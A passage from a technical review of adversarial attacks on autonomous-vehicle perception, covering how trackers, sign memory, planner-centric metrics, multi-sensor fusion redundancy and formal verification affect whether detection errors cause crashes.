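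Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs each. They report that the attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line. They explain that the tracker already had a track for the sign when the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the attacked YOLOv3 detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away.

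The 71% figure exaggerates how well the tracker compensates for missed detections. It is YOLOv2's average over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The five farthest ranges therefore counted as almost complete successes for the attack. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would have had an "attack success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack had a clear effect only in the last 10 metres, when the car should already have been braking.

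Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which a missed detection can affect whether the car stops in time. Detections inside the braking distance come too late, and beyond its normal range the detector would miss the object even without an attack. The table gives the success rates of the original and redesigned attacks over all distances and over this critical range.

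| Detector | Attack | All distances | Critical range | Runs in which the car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at all three speeds |
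| YOLOv5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 0% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned attacks caused violations in about 70% of runs on average, after a further change raised the YOLOv5 result at 25 mph to 10%. The success rate in the critical range separates harmful attacks from harmless ones much better than the overall success rate does. One attack with an overall rate of 62% made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph, while another with 71% had no effect at 25 mph.

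The table leaves out three combinations of detector and speed. Wang and colleagues say they include only cases where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, so it apparently did not always stop in the other three. That inference conflicts with their first results table, which shows zero violations for ordinary signs at every speed. The finding that the original attacks were harmless may therefore be based on fewer conditions than it seems.

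Whether single-frame failures make the car run a stop sign also depends on its tracker settings and how hard it brakes. Wang and colleagues varied both when they repeated the original YOLOv5 attack at 35 mph. With gentle braking, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings (H = 4 and R = 6) and in 50% with those of an older version of Autoware (H = 3 and R = 5). With hard braking, the car always stopped. Gentle braking has to begin farther from the sign, where the attack hides the sign more often.

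Pedestrians were at greater risk. Collisions occurred in 47% of runs with an existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and in 82% with the redesigned version. The results table has no figures for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened anyway. Even so, the results show that the finding for stop signs does not hold for every object.

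### What random misses leave out

By discarding detections at random, Wang and colleagues assumed that misses within a distance range are independent. At 25 mph, a car covers five metres in 0.45 seconds, or nine frames at 20 frames per second. Suppose the miss rate in that range is 60%, and the tracker uses Apollo's settings:

| | Independent frames | Same result in all nine frames |
|---|---|---|
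| Six misses from a given frame on, which delete a track | 5% | 60% |
| Four detections from a given frame on, which confirm a track | 3% | 40% |

Real attacks probably lie between these extremes, since a pattern that works in one frame will often work in the next, where the angle and lighting are similar. The simulation could therefore underestimate both the risk of losing an existing track and the chance of confirming one quickly. Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would have avoided the assumption that frames are independent.

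Another approach is to search for harmful errors instead of drawing them at random. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a learned model of a detector's mistakes, which can depend on an object's position, other objects and the map. It uses this model to find plausible mistakes that push a planner towards a safety violation. This is a harder test for the planner, but it does not measure how often such mistakes occur.

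### Cars that remember signs

The third study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), tested four real cars, all recent models from major brands, that recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory. They displayed a stop sign until they had passed its position, and a speed limit once they had reached it.

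An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must prevent every detection that is long enough to enter its memory. An attacker who wants to make the car see a false sign needs only one. Let f₁ to fₙ be the attack's success rates in n equal distance segments, d the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest detection that it remembers. The car then has m = d / (v · t) opportunities to memorise the sign, and Wang and colleagues estimate the system-level success rates as

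hiding: (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

false sign: 1 − ((1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ))^(m/n)

Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, so its average success rate is 50%. If it hides a real sign, the car detects the sign in the first half and keeps it in memory, so the attack fails every time. If it creates a false sign, the car detects that sign in the second half and keeps it in memory, so the attack succeeds every time. If the attack instead had a 50% chance of working at each of five independent opportunities, it would hide a real sign 3% of the time and create a false one 97% of the time.

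When the researchers applied the formulas to earlier attacks, the ranking changed. One attack hid a stop sign in 87% of frames, and the false sign from the same study worked in about a third as many. At system level, the estimated success rates were 45% for hiding the sign and 88% for the false sign. The other two hiding attacks fell from 57% and 48% of frames to estimated system-level rates of 7% and 5%.

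The formulas multiply the rates as if the opportunities were independent, which exaggerates the difference between the two attacks. If all five opportunities in the example always had the same outcome, both attacks would work 50% of the time. When the rates are equal, creating a false sign is never harder than hiding a real one, but how much easier it is depends on the correlation between frames.

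In the road test, the researchers tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations always worked and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacks weren't designed for. Wang and colleagues suggest sign memory as a major reason for the difference, but their results give this little support. All six combinations tried on the one car without sign memory failed, and both successes were against a car that had it. The commercial detectors may have differed too much from the academic ones for the attacks to work.

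The low test speed also made it harder to hide signs from the cars. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack works 90% of the time in every segment, the formula gives a hiding success of 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

Later work on false signs relies on the same effect. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a false stop sign that a detector recognised in 48% of frames at night, and argues that sign memory would raise this to 100% for the whole system. The paper infers the 100% figure from the earlier study rather than measuring it in a night-time attack on a car.

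Memory therefore makes lasting misses rarer and false objects more harmful, and the two kinds of error need different guarantees. To show that a car with sign memory will not overlook a real sign, a verifier only has to show that one detection during the approach lasts long enough to be stored, which is much less than showing a detection in every frame. To rule out false signs, the verifier has to show that no false detection ever lasts that long. If one frame were enough, a detector with a single false sign in 100,000 frames would store a false sign about every 83 minutes at 20 frames per second.

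A car can safely keep using a stop sign's last detected position for a minute because the sign doesn't move, but a pedestrian may have moved after two seconds.

### When errors persist

Newer experiments support the view that trackers cope with brief errors but not with persistent ones. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked every frame of 300-frame simulated drives on seven maps. Their attack filled the image with false boxes instead of hiding objects. They measured the effect with higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), which combines detection quality with the consistency of identities. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% for all four trackers. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%.

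In the first few frames, false boxes were rare and the trackers were largely unaffected. Later, MOTA fell as low as −773%, which means errors outnumbered real objects by almost nine to one. This score overstates the danger if the false boxes belong to classes that a driving system ignores. In a variant that used one fixed pattern for all frames, most false boxes were labelled "bird" or "chair", classes that Wu and colleagues say driving systems often filter out. The experiment also tested nothing beyond the tracker, so it did not measure rates of collisions or needless braking.

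*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) included the brakes but used a simple tracker. In simulated motorway driving, removing the car ahead from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. False obstacles triggered emergency braking in 42% of runs, and in most of these cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

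A tracker with a two-second memory would have bridged many of those gaps, and a stricter rule for new tracks would have rejected some of the false obstacles. The results are therefore more informative about weak temporal filtering than about driving systems in general. Oddly, emergency braking occurred in 6% of runs without added errors, although the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds and the brakes were supposed to engage at 1.2 seconds.

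Crashes can also follow from a detector's ordinary mistakes. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searched for scenes that Apollo's perception handles badly. Of 1,200 simulation rounds, 11 ended badly, eight of them in a collision. In one, Apollo perceived a pedestrian only 45% of the time during the four seconds before the crash. The rate rose to 100% about half a second before impact, too late to prevent it. Because the method looks for difficult scenes, 11 in 1,200 is not an estimate of the risk on ordinary roads. The result is consistent with the finding that most errors are harmless, since 99% of the rounds did not end badly.

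### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

Like MOTA, average precision gives a distant missed object the same weight as one straight ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much an error changes the car's plan. They trained a neural planner on recorded drives to predict where the car will be over the next four seconds. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. For each future moment, it gives a probability for every position on a grid. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

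PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) · ln(Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x))

Here Pₜ(x) is the probability of position x at time t given the true objects, and Qₜ(x) is the same given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose there are only two possible positions, "before the crosswalk" and "beyond it", and one moment in time:

| Error | True plan (before / beyond) | Plan with the error | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed car in a side street | 90% / 10% | 88% / 12% | 0.002 |
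| Missed pedestrian on the crosswalk | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1.76 |
| False pedestrian on the crosswalk | 10% / 90% | 90% / 10% | 1.76 |

PKL distinguishes the irrelevant error from the other two, but it does not distinguish an error that could cause a collision from one that causes a needless stop. It also assumes that other road users do not react during those four seconds. When PKL and a standard score disagreed about which scene had the worse errors, people sided with PKL 79% of the time, but this comparison with human judgement does not show whether PKL predicts crashes.

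Such scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based metric, warns that scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same planner.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, checked such metrics against driving in a simulator. They trained eight types of LiDAR detector, took two versions of each and drove 36 routes with each of the 16, using the same tracker and planner throughout. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with driving performance and with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

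| Score | Driving performance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score (average precision plus errors in position, size, direction and speed) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's final point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

This is the best evidence that ordinary detection scores do predict how a system behaves. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96. The planner-based scores tested did worse, although they did not include PKL.

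The result is compatible with the attack studies. Schreier and colleagues compared detectors whose natural errors probably had similar patterns, so a detector with fewer errors also had fewer dangerous ones. An attack, however, can change where and when errors occur without changing their number much. Eight of the 16 detectors had also completed only half of their training, which widened the range of quality and made a high correlation easier to obtain. With so few detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with average precision runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so the order of the scores is uncertain. A correlation can show which detector is likely to drive better, but it can't show whether any of them is safe.

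The result for changes in the path may be weak because the metric measures only distance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found no significant correlation between such distances and driving quality in simulation. A score that included safety and progress correlated with driving quality at 0.90. The study is about planning, not detection, but it suggests that a planner-based metric should measure the consequences of a change in the path as well as its size.

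Some recent metrics judge detection errors by their effect on driving. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that affect planning, and compares the corners of boxes because the planner has to steer around them. *EPSM* (2025) accounts for the likely severity of a collision and the effect of lane detection errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) expresses errors in terms of braking, and treats misses and false objects differently.

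For a stationary object at distance D, a car with speed v and reaction time r needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2 · (D − v · r))

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, which is moderate braking. If the system misses the pedestrian until they are 20 metres away, the vehicle must brake at 6.1 m/s², an emergency stop. For a miss, Kaul and colleagues record the highest deceleration required while it lasts. For a false object, they multiply the average deceleration by the object's duration, so a persistent false object that requires only light braking can score worse than a brief one straight ahead.

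They applied this to three combinations of detector and tracker on two driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. On one dataset, CenterPoint produced more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 tracks against 36,239), but they caused a third less unnecessary braking in total because AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer. The third system, BEVFusion, had by far the least unnecessary braking but missed the most cars.

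The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. The check for a possible collision does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars above the critical threshold on that dataset were not in the car's path. The recorded car also never reacts to a false object, so the metric counts the same braking again in every frame. The highest loss for a falsely detected car was 200 metres per second, several times the speed of any car on the road. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find errors that deserve a closer look, but say the metrics cannot replace tests in which the car responds.

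## What does combining several sensors add?

Most of the attacks described so far deceived a single camera. In a car that also has LiDAR and radar, another sensor may detect a pedestrian the camera detector misses. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the sensors fail together and on what the system does when they disagree.

### Where the sensors come together

Engineers distinguish fusion designs by the point at which the data from different sensors meet:

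- **Early fusion** combines the raw data, for example by adding the colour of the matching camera pixel to each LiDAR point. One detector processes the result, so every candidate box depends on both sensors from the start.
- **Mid-level fusion** gives each sensor its own network layers, which turn the raw data into features (internal numbers that describe edges, shapes and the like). Later layers combine the features and output the candidate boxes.
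- **Late fusion** runs a complete detector for each sensor and combines the resulting boxes, usually after NMS. Autoware's tracker does this when it matches detections from several sensors to the same tracks.

With early or mid-level fusion, a network can combine weak evidence from both sensors to detect a pedestrian that it would miss with either sensor alone. But *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) points out that fusion can improve accuracy without providing redundancy. If the camera fails, a fused system may no longer be able to classify objects. The racing car in that paper therefore uses the camera and the LiDAR separately to estimate the position and colour of the landmarks beside the track.

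### Accepting either sensor or requiring both

Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real objects and reports a false object in 1% of clear-road situations, and all errors are independent.

| An object counts if it is reported by | Missed objects | False objects |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
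| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any of three sensors | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Accepting an object from either sensor makes misses rare but almost doubles the false alarms, while requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms rare but almost doubles the misses. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* likewise reports that, with three sensors, unnecessary braking triples if the car brakes whenever any one of them triggers it. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error.

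The rule must also determine whether two boxes show the same object. If a knock turns the camera by one degree, an object 40 metres away seems to move 0.7 metres sideways, which is more than the width of most pedestrians. The camera and LiDAR boxes may then no longer overlap. A system that requires both sensors to agree would discard a pedestrian whom both had detected, and one that accepts either would report two pedestrians. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), each sensor still appears healthy during such a calibration fault, so the system has to monitor the calibration as well.

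### Two sensors that miss for the same reason

If two sensors each miss 1% of objects independently, both miss the same object in 1 case in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause that always affects both, that cause alone makes both sensors miss 10 objects in 10,000, and eliminating every other miss would not lower that number. The remaining misses, 0.9% for each sensor, coincide by chance in 0.9% × 0.9% of cases, or about 0.8 in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent sensors.

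Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, express this with the correlation ρ between the failures of two subsystems. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the subsystems always fail together. If each fails with a small probability p, then

probability that both fail ≈ ρ · p + p²

The example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. For p = 1%, the result changes quickly with ρ:

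| Correlation | Objects missed by both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

Two sensors' errors can be correlated even if no single event disables both. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10% of objects in fog and 0.5% otherwise, 5% of driving takes place in fog, and their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses just under 1% of objects on average. Multiplying the two averages gives a rate of about 1 object in 10,000 missed by both sensors, but the actual rate is about 5 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 100 in fog.

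Distance and occlusion impair both the camera and the LiDAR. A parked van hides a child from both sensors, and a distant pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. Software can also be a shared cause of error, because a frozen frame or a delay can corrupt the data before fusion.

Different sensors also supply different information. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover, not by how many there are. A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar has three ways to detect a large obstacle, but only the camera can read the colour of a traffic light.

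### The case for separate subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made the most detailed public case for redundancy. Its argument starts from the amount of testing required. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, which the paper equates to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

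The paper instead proposes three subsystems, based on different technologies and engineered separately, that vote by majority on whether a situation is dangerous. It assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, for some constant c, which is a weaker requirement than full independence. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the vote misses one with probability at most 3cp², because at least one of the three possible pairs must fail together. The same bound applies to false alarms, so the total probability of either error is at most 6cp².

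For c = 1 and the target of one in a billion, p can be as high as 0.000013, or one failure in about 77,000 hours. The paper concludes that about 100,000 test examples for each subsystem could replace a billion for the whole system.

It also gives physical reasons to expect nearly independent errors. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. In fog and snow, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas LiDAR may report false ones because particles in the air reflect its pulses. These errors do not coincide because the analysis counts misses and false objects separately.

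Mobileye later described a design with two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and LiDAR, each of which builds a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) reports that the company ran a separate fleet of test cars for each channel to ensure that each could drive alone. It quotes chief executive Amnon Shashua, who compares the chance of both channels failing at once to the chance of an iPhone and an Android phone crashing at once. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the validation effort at tens of thousands of hours per channel, against hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensors early. Shashua adds that a car with two channels can continue safely if one fails. The second channel therefore helps when a camera breaks, even if the two channels' ordinary errors are correlated.

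The 2024 lecture *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, extended the vote to questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. A primary system proposes an answer and a guardian system checks it. If the guardian rejects the answer, the car uses a fallback system's answer instead. The result is wrong only if at least two systems fail, for example if the primary system proposes a wrong answer and the guardian accepts it. If each system fails independently in 1% of cases, the combination fails in 0.03%, the same as with a two-out-of-three vote.

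The lecture also argues against training one network on all the sensors at once. In an artificial data set, two easily interpreted inputs represent radar and LiDAR, and a harder one represents the camera. Each gives the wrong answer with a small probability ε. Training a separate network for each input and taking a vote reduces the error to the order of ε². The error of a jointly trained network stays at ε for a long time, probably because the network learns the easy inputs first and then has few errors left from which to learn the hard one. The theorem identifies a real risk of joint training, but it assumes that the inputs fail independently and does not show how often real driving networks have this problem.

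*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar case for independent subsystems, and argues that a sensing error with no effect on safety should not count as a failure. On that view, only dangerous errors need to be independent. Mobileye does not base its safety case on failure rates alone, and *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a long average time between failures critical but not sufficient.

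### How independent would the subsystems have to be?

Keeping c small is a stricter requirement when the subsystems fail less often. In the example with 1% misses and a tenth of them shared, c is about 11. If each subsystem failed only once in 77,000 hours and a tenth of failures were still shared, the two would fail together about once in 770,000 hours, and c would be about 7,700. To keep c at 10, no more than about one failure in 7,700 could have a shared cause. Mobileye's current description of its methodology goes further than the 2017 paper by treating the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which amounts to setting c to 1.

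Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how correlation affects the amount of test data needed. In their most favourable case, they set the target at a tenth of the fatal accident rate of human drivers in Germany and allot half of the remaining risk to perception.

| System under test | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| One system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion |
| Two subsystems, independent errors | 52 million |
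| Two subsystems, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three subsystems, independent errors | 1.5 million |
| Three subsystems, correlation 0.01 | 5 billion |

With two subsystems, even an error correlation of 0.01 requires about 700 times as much data as independent errors would, although still far less than a direct test. To get the full reduction in data, engineers would have to show that the correlation is about as small as each subsystem's failure probability. Gottschalk and colleagues find that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Suppose a camera and a second subsystem each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the target is one joint failure in a billion hours. Engineers then have to show that at most one camera failure in 10,000 coincides with a failure of the other subsystem. This requires about 30,000 camera failures with no coincidences, which would take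 three billion hours to collect. Separate validation therefore saves data only if something other than road statistics, such as a physical argument, establishes that the errors are independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations, but in simple image classification rather than driving. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71. Separate training images reduced it to 0.58, while a different network design or different starting values made almost no difference. With separate images, each network got about 10% of the letters wrong. At a correlation of 0.58, both would be wrong on about 6.5% of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, separate training images reduced the correlation from about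 0.74 to 0.65.

The correlation was close to 1 for the images on which the two networks were most confident. When one network was wrong on these images, the other almost always was too, so comparing their answers would have given no warning. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

In another test, each network was given a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the savings that would be possible with independent networks. Views of one digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't directly apply to such different sensors. The experiments show that separately trained networks are not automatically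 independent, but they don't measure the correlation between Mobileye's channels, which could be far lower.

### Deceiving the camera and the LiDAR together

Fusion protects against an attacker who can deceive only one sensor. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the first security study of fused perception, showed that one physical object can deceive both sensors. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points, so a single shape can mislead both. The attack worked from different positions, against different fusion algorithms, and with a 3D-printed object recorded by real sensors.

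An ordinary car at an unusual angle can also make a fused detector fail. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested four detectors in a driving simulator. MonoCon uses only a camera and SECOND uses only LiDAR. CLOCs combines the candidate boxes of a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, and FocalsConv combines features inside the network. All four found the car ahead in every scene when the car was in its normal position. Huang and colleagues then searched for the angle at which each detector did worst.

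When the car was turned by up to 20 degrees either way, CLOCs' confidence never fell below 0.8. At up to 30 degrees, it could be pushed below 0.8 in 97% of the scenes. FocalsConv's confidence stayed high in 98% of them, but a turn of up to 15 degrees could reduce its IoU below 0.5 in every scene, so it could detect the car but misplace the box. At the largest angles, CLOCs placed its boxes more reliably than either single-sensor detector.

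### What COMMIT certifies

*COMMIT* also provides what Huang and colleagues call the first robustness certificates for fused detectors. The certificates cover turning the car ahead by up to 30 degrees either way and placing it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Both changes affect the image and the LiDAR points together, and both occur in traffic, unlike the pixel noise in most proofs about single images.

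The method extends median smoothing to two sensors. It divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the data at each step, or 600,000 in all. Let Mₓ be the largest change in the image between an allowed angle and the nearest tested one, and Mₚ the same for the LiDAR points. If σₓ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the added noise, the median confidence at any allowed angle is at least as high as the lowest result, over all tested angles, at the percentile

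Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

If Mₓ/σₓ is 0.6 and Mₚ/σₚ is 0.8, the square root is 1 and the percentile is the 16th. So if the 16th percentile of the confidence is at least 0.8 at every tested angle, the smoothed detector's confidence cannot fall below 0.8 between those angles. A similar calculation gives a range for each box coordinate and then a lower bound on the 3D IoU.

For each type of change, the table shows the share of the 62 scenes in which *COMMIT* could certify a confidence of at least 0.8, then the share in which it could certify an IoU of at least 0.5.

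| Detector | Sensors | Turned up to 10° | Turned up to 30° | 10 to 15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 27% / 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 89% / 100% | 50% / 53% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight a certified detection rate of 100% and a certified IoU rate of 53% for turns of up to 30 degrees, but the two figures come from different detectors. A braking system needs both properties in the same scene. For CLOCs at up to 30 degrees, the published rates imply only that both hold in between 3% and 50% of scenes. Fusion did not always improve the guarantee, since the camera-only detector had a higher certified confidence rate than CLOCs at that angle. The zeros for SECOND partly reflect the strict threshold of 0.8, which is more than twice the threshold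 Autoware uses for its default LiDAR detector.

The certificates hold with 95% confidence. They depend on the assumption that, within a very small range of angles, the two end points differ the most, which Huang and colleagues tested but could not prove. The scenes come from 15 places in one simulated town, and the images are only 64 by 87 pixels. As with other smoothing methods, the guarantee does not apply to the original detector.

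*COMMIT* treats the detector as a black box, so its guarantee covers any NMS that runs inside the detector. But it considers only the highest-scoring box for one car, so it does not address whether NMS would delete a second car's box. It does not include tracking, but its distance certificate covers every position between 10 and 15 metres. The certificate therefore applies to successive frames as the gap to the car ahead changes, provided the rest of the scene stays the same.

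### What a proof about one sensor's detector contributes

With early or mid-level fusion, there is no separate camera detector to verify. A proof has to cover the combined network and the allowed changes to all its inputs. With late fusion, the value of a proof about the camera detector depends on the rule:

| Fusion rule | If the camera detector provably finds the object | If it provably reports no false object |
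|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | The fused system finds it too | The other sensor can still add one |
| Both of two sensors | The other sensor can still miss it | The fused system reports none |
| Two of three sensors | The system misses it only if both others do | The system reports one only if both others do |

The table assumes that fusion leaves a verified box unchanged. If the system averages the camera's box with a badly placed LiDAR box, the result may no longer have the IoU that the proof guarantees. In a tracker like Autoware's, the camera's channel must also be allowed to start tracks.

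Suppose the camera and LiDAR detectors are each statistically guaranteed to miss a certain pedestrian in at most 2% of cases. However their errors are related, the system misses the pedestrian in at most 2% of cases if it accepts a detection from either sensor, and in at most 4% if it requires detections from both. Multiplying the two rates to get a limit of 0.04% for the either-sensor system is valid only if the errors are independent.

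Independence is a reasonable assumption for a guarantee about random sensor noise, such as the one by Liu and colleagues. The noise in a camera chip has little to do with the noise in a LiDAR receiver, so the engineer could justify 0.04% for a fixed scene. But this figure leaves out shared causes that can make both detectors fail, such as fog, a parked van or an unusual shape, because they are part of the scene, which is held fixed.

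## Can perception and control be verified together?

A guarantee for a fixed scene doesn't show that a moving car will stop, because perception and control form a loop. The state of the world, such as the car's speed and its distance from a pedestrian, affects the camera image. The image affects how hard the car brakes, and braking changes the state.

Engineers have equations for the car's motion. Reachability analysis uses them to calculate every state the car could reach from a given set of starting states, and if none of these is a collision, the car is safe. But no equation gives the camera image for a given state. A distance of 30 metres and a speed of 15 m/s don't determine the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the height of the sun or the dirt on the lens, and the detector's output depends on all of them. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic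 World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, name this missing equation as one of two main obstacles to verifying camera-based control. The other is that images have so many pixels that bounds on them quickly become loose.

Researchers have three main ways around the missing equation. They can describe the camera's geometry, train a network to generate the images, or leave the images out and assume a perception contract, which is a limit on perception errors strict enough to keep the system safe.

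### Camera geometry

Part of image formation follows an equation. In the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point, an object of height H at distance Z appears f · H / Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall at 40 metres is therefore 128 pixels tall at 31.25 metres. The model gives the object's position and size in the image but not its appearance, so it works best for objects with a standard shape, such as runway markings.

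Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use the pinhole model to find a camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a known target:

1. Before operation, divide all possible poses into groups and calculate every pixel that the target could occupy for each group.
2. When an image arrives, discard every group that could not have produced it.
3. In the remaining groups, use the corners of the target to rule out further poses.

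The true pose was among the remaining poses for all 100 synthetic landing images and all 138 real images of a vehicle sign. After simple noise removal, an average of 1.2% of the pose space remained for the real images.

The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible, that the camera reliably records its edges and that at most 1% of the pixels are wrong, a limit the researchers chose from experiments. The method uses no neural detector and doesn't include control. It took 2.1 seconds to process each cleaned image on a laptop processor, and a car at 15 m/s travels about 32 metres in that time. Faster code would reduce the delay, but the method would still be hard to apply to pedestrians because they have no standard shape.

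*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) analyses perception and control in a closed loop. Its method moves individual objects within a scene by limited amounts, which fits driving better than rotating or scaling the whole image. It calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel could take, then passes these bounds through an image-based controller and the equations of motion to find the reachable states.

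### Generated images

A second network that generates an image from the state can also replace the camera in the proof. A verifier can then bound the whole loop with the methods it uses for other networks, but the proof covers only the generated images.

Geng, Li and colleagues applied this to a car that approaches a stopped vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller is a small network that turns a 96 by 96 greyscale image directly into a brake command, without bounding boxes. The car starts 6 to 8 metres from the vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s. It must never hit the vehicle, and after two seconds it must be within 3.5 metres of it. With 800 seconds of computing time, the verifier reached a definite answer for 44% of the starting states.

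Researchers disagree about how much the generated images should vary. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which combine the state with random numbers to produce varied images. The random numbers have no physical meaning, so a range of them doesn't correspond to any particular weather or lighting. Geng, Li and colleagues removed them and generated one image per state, which made the final bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

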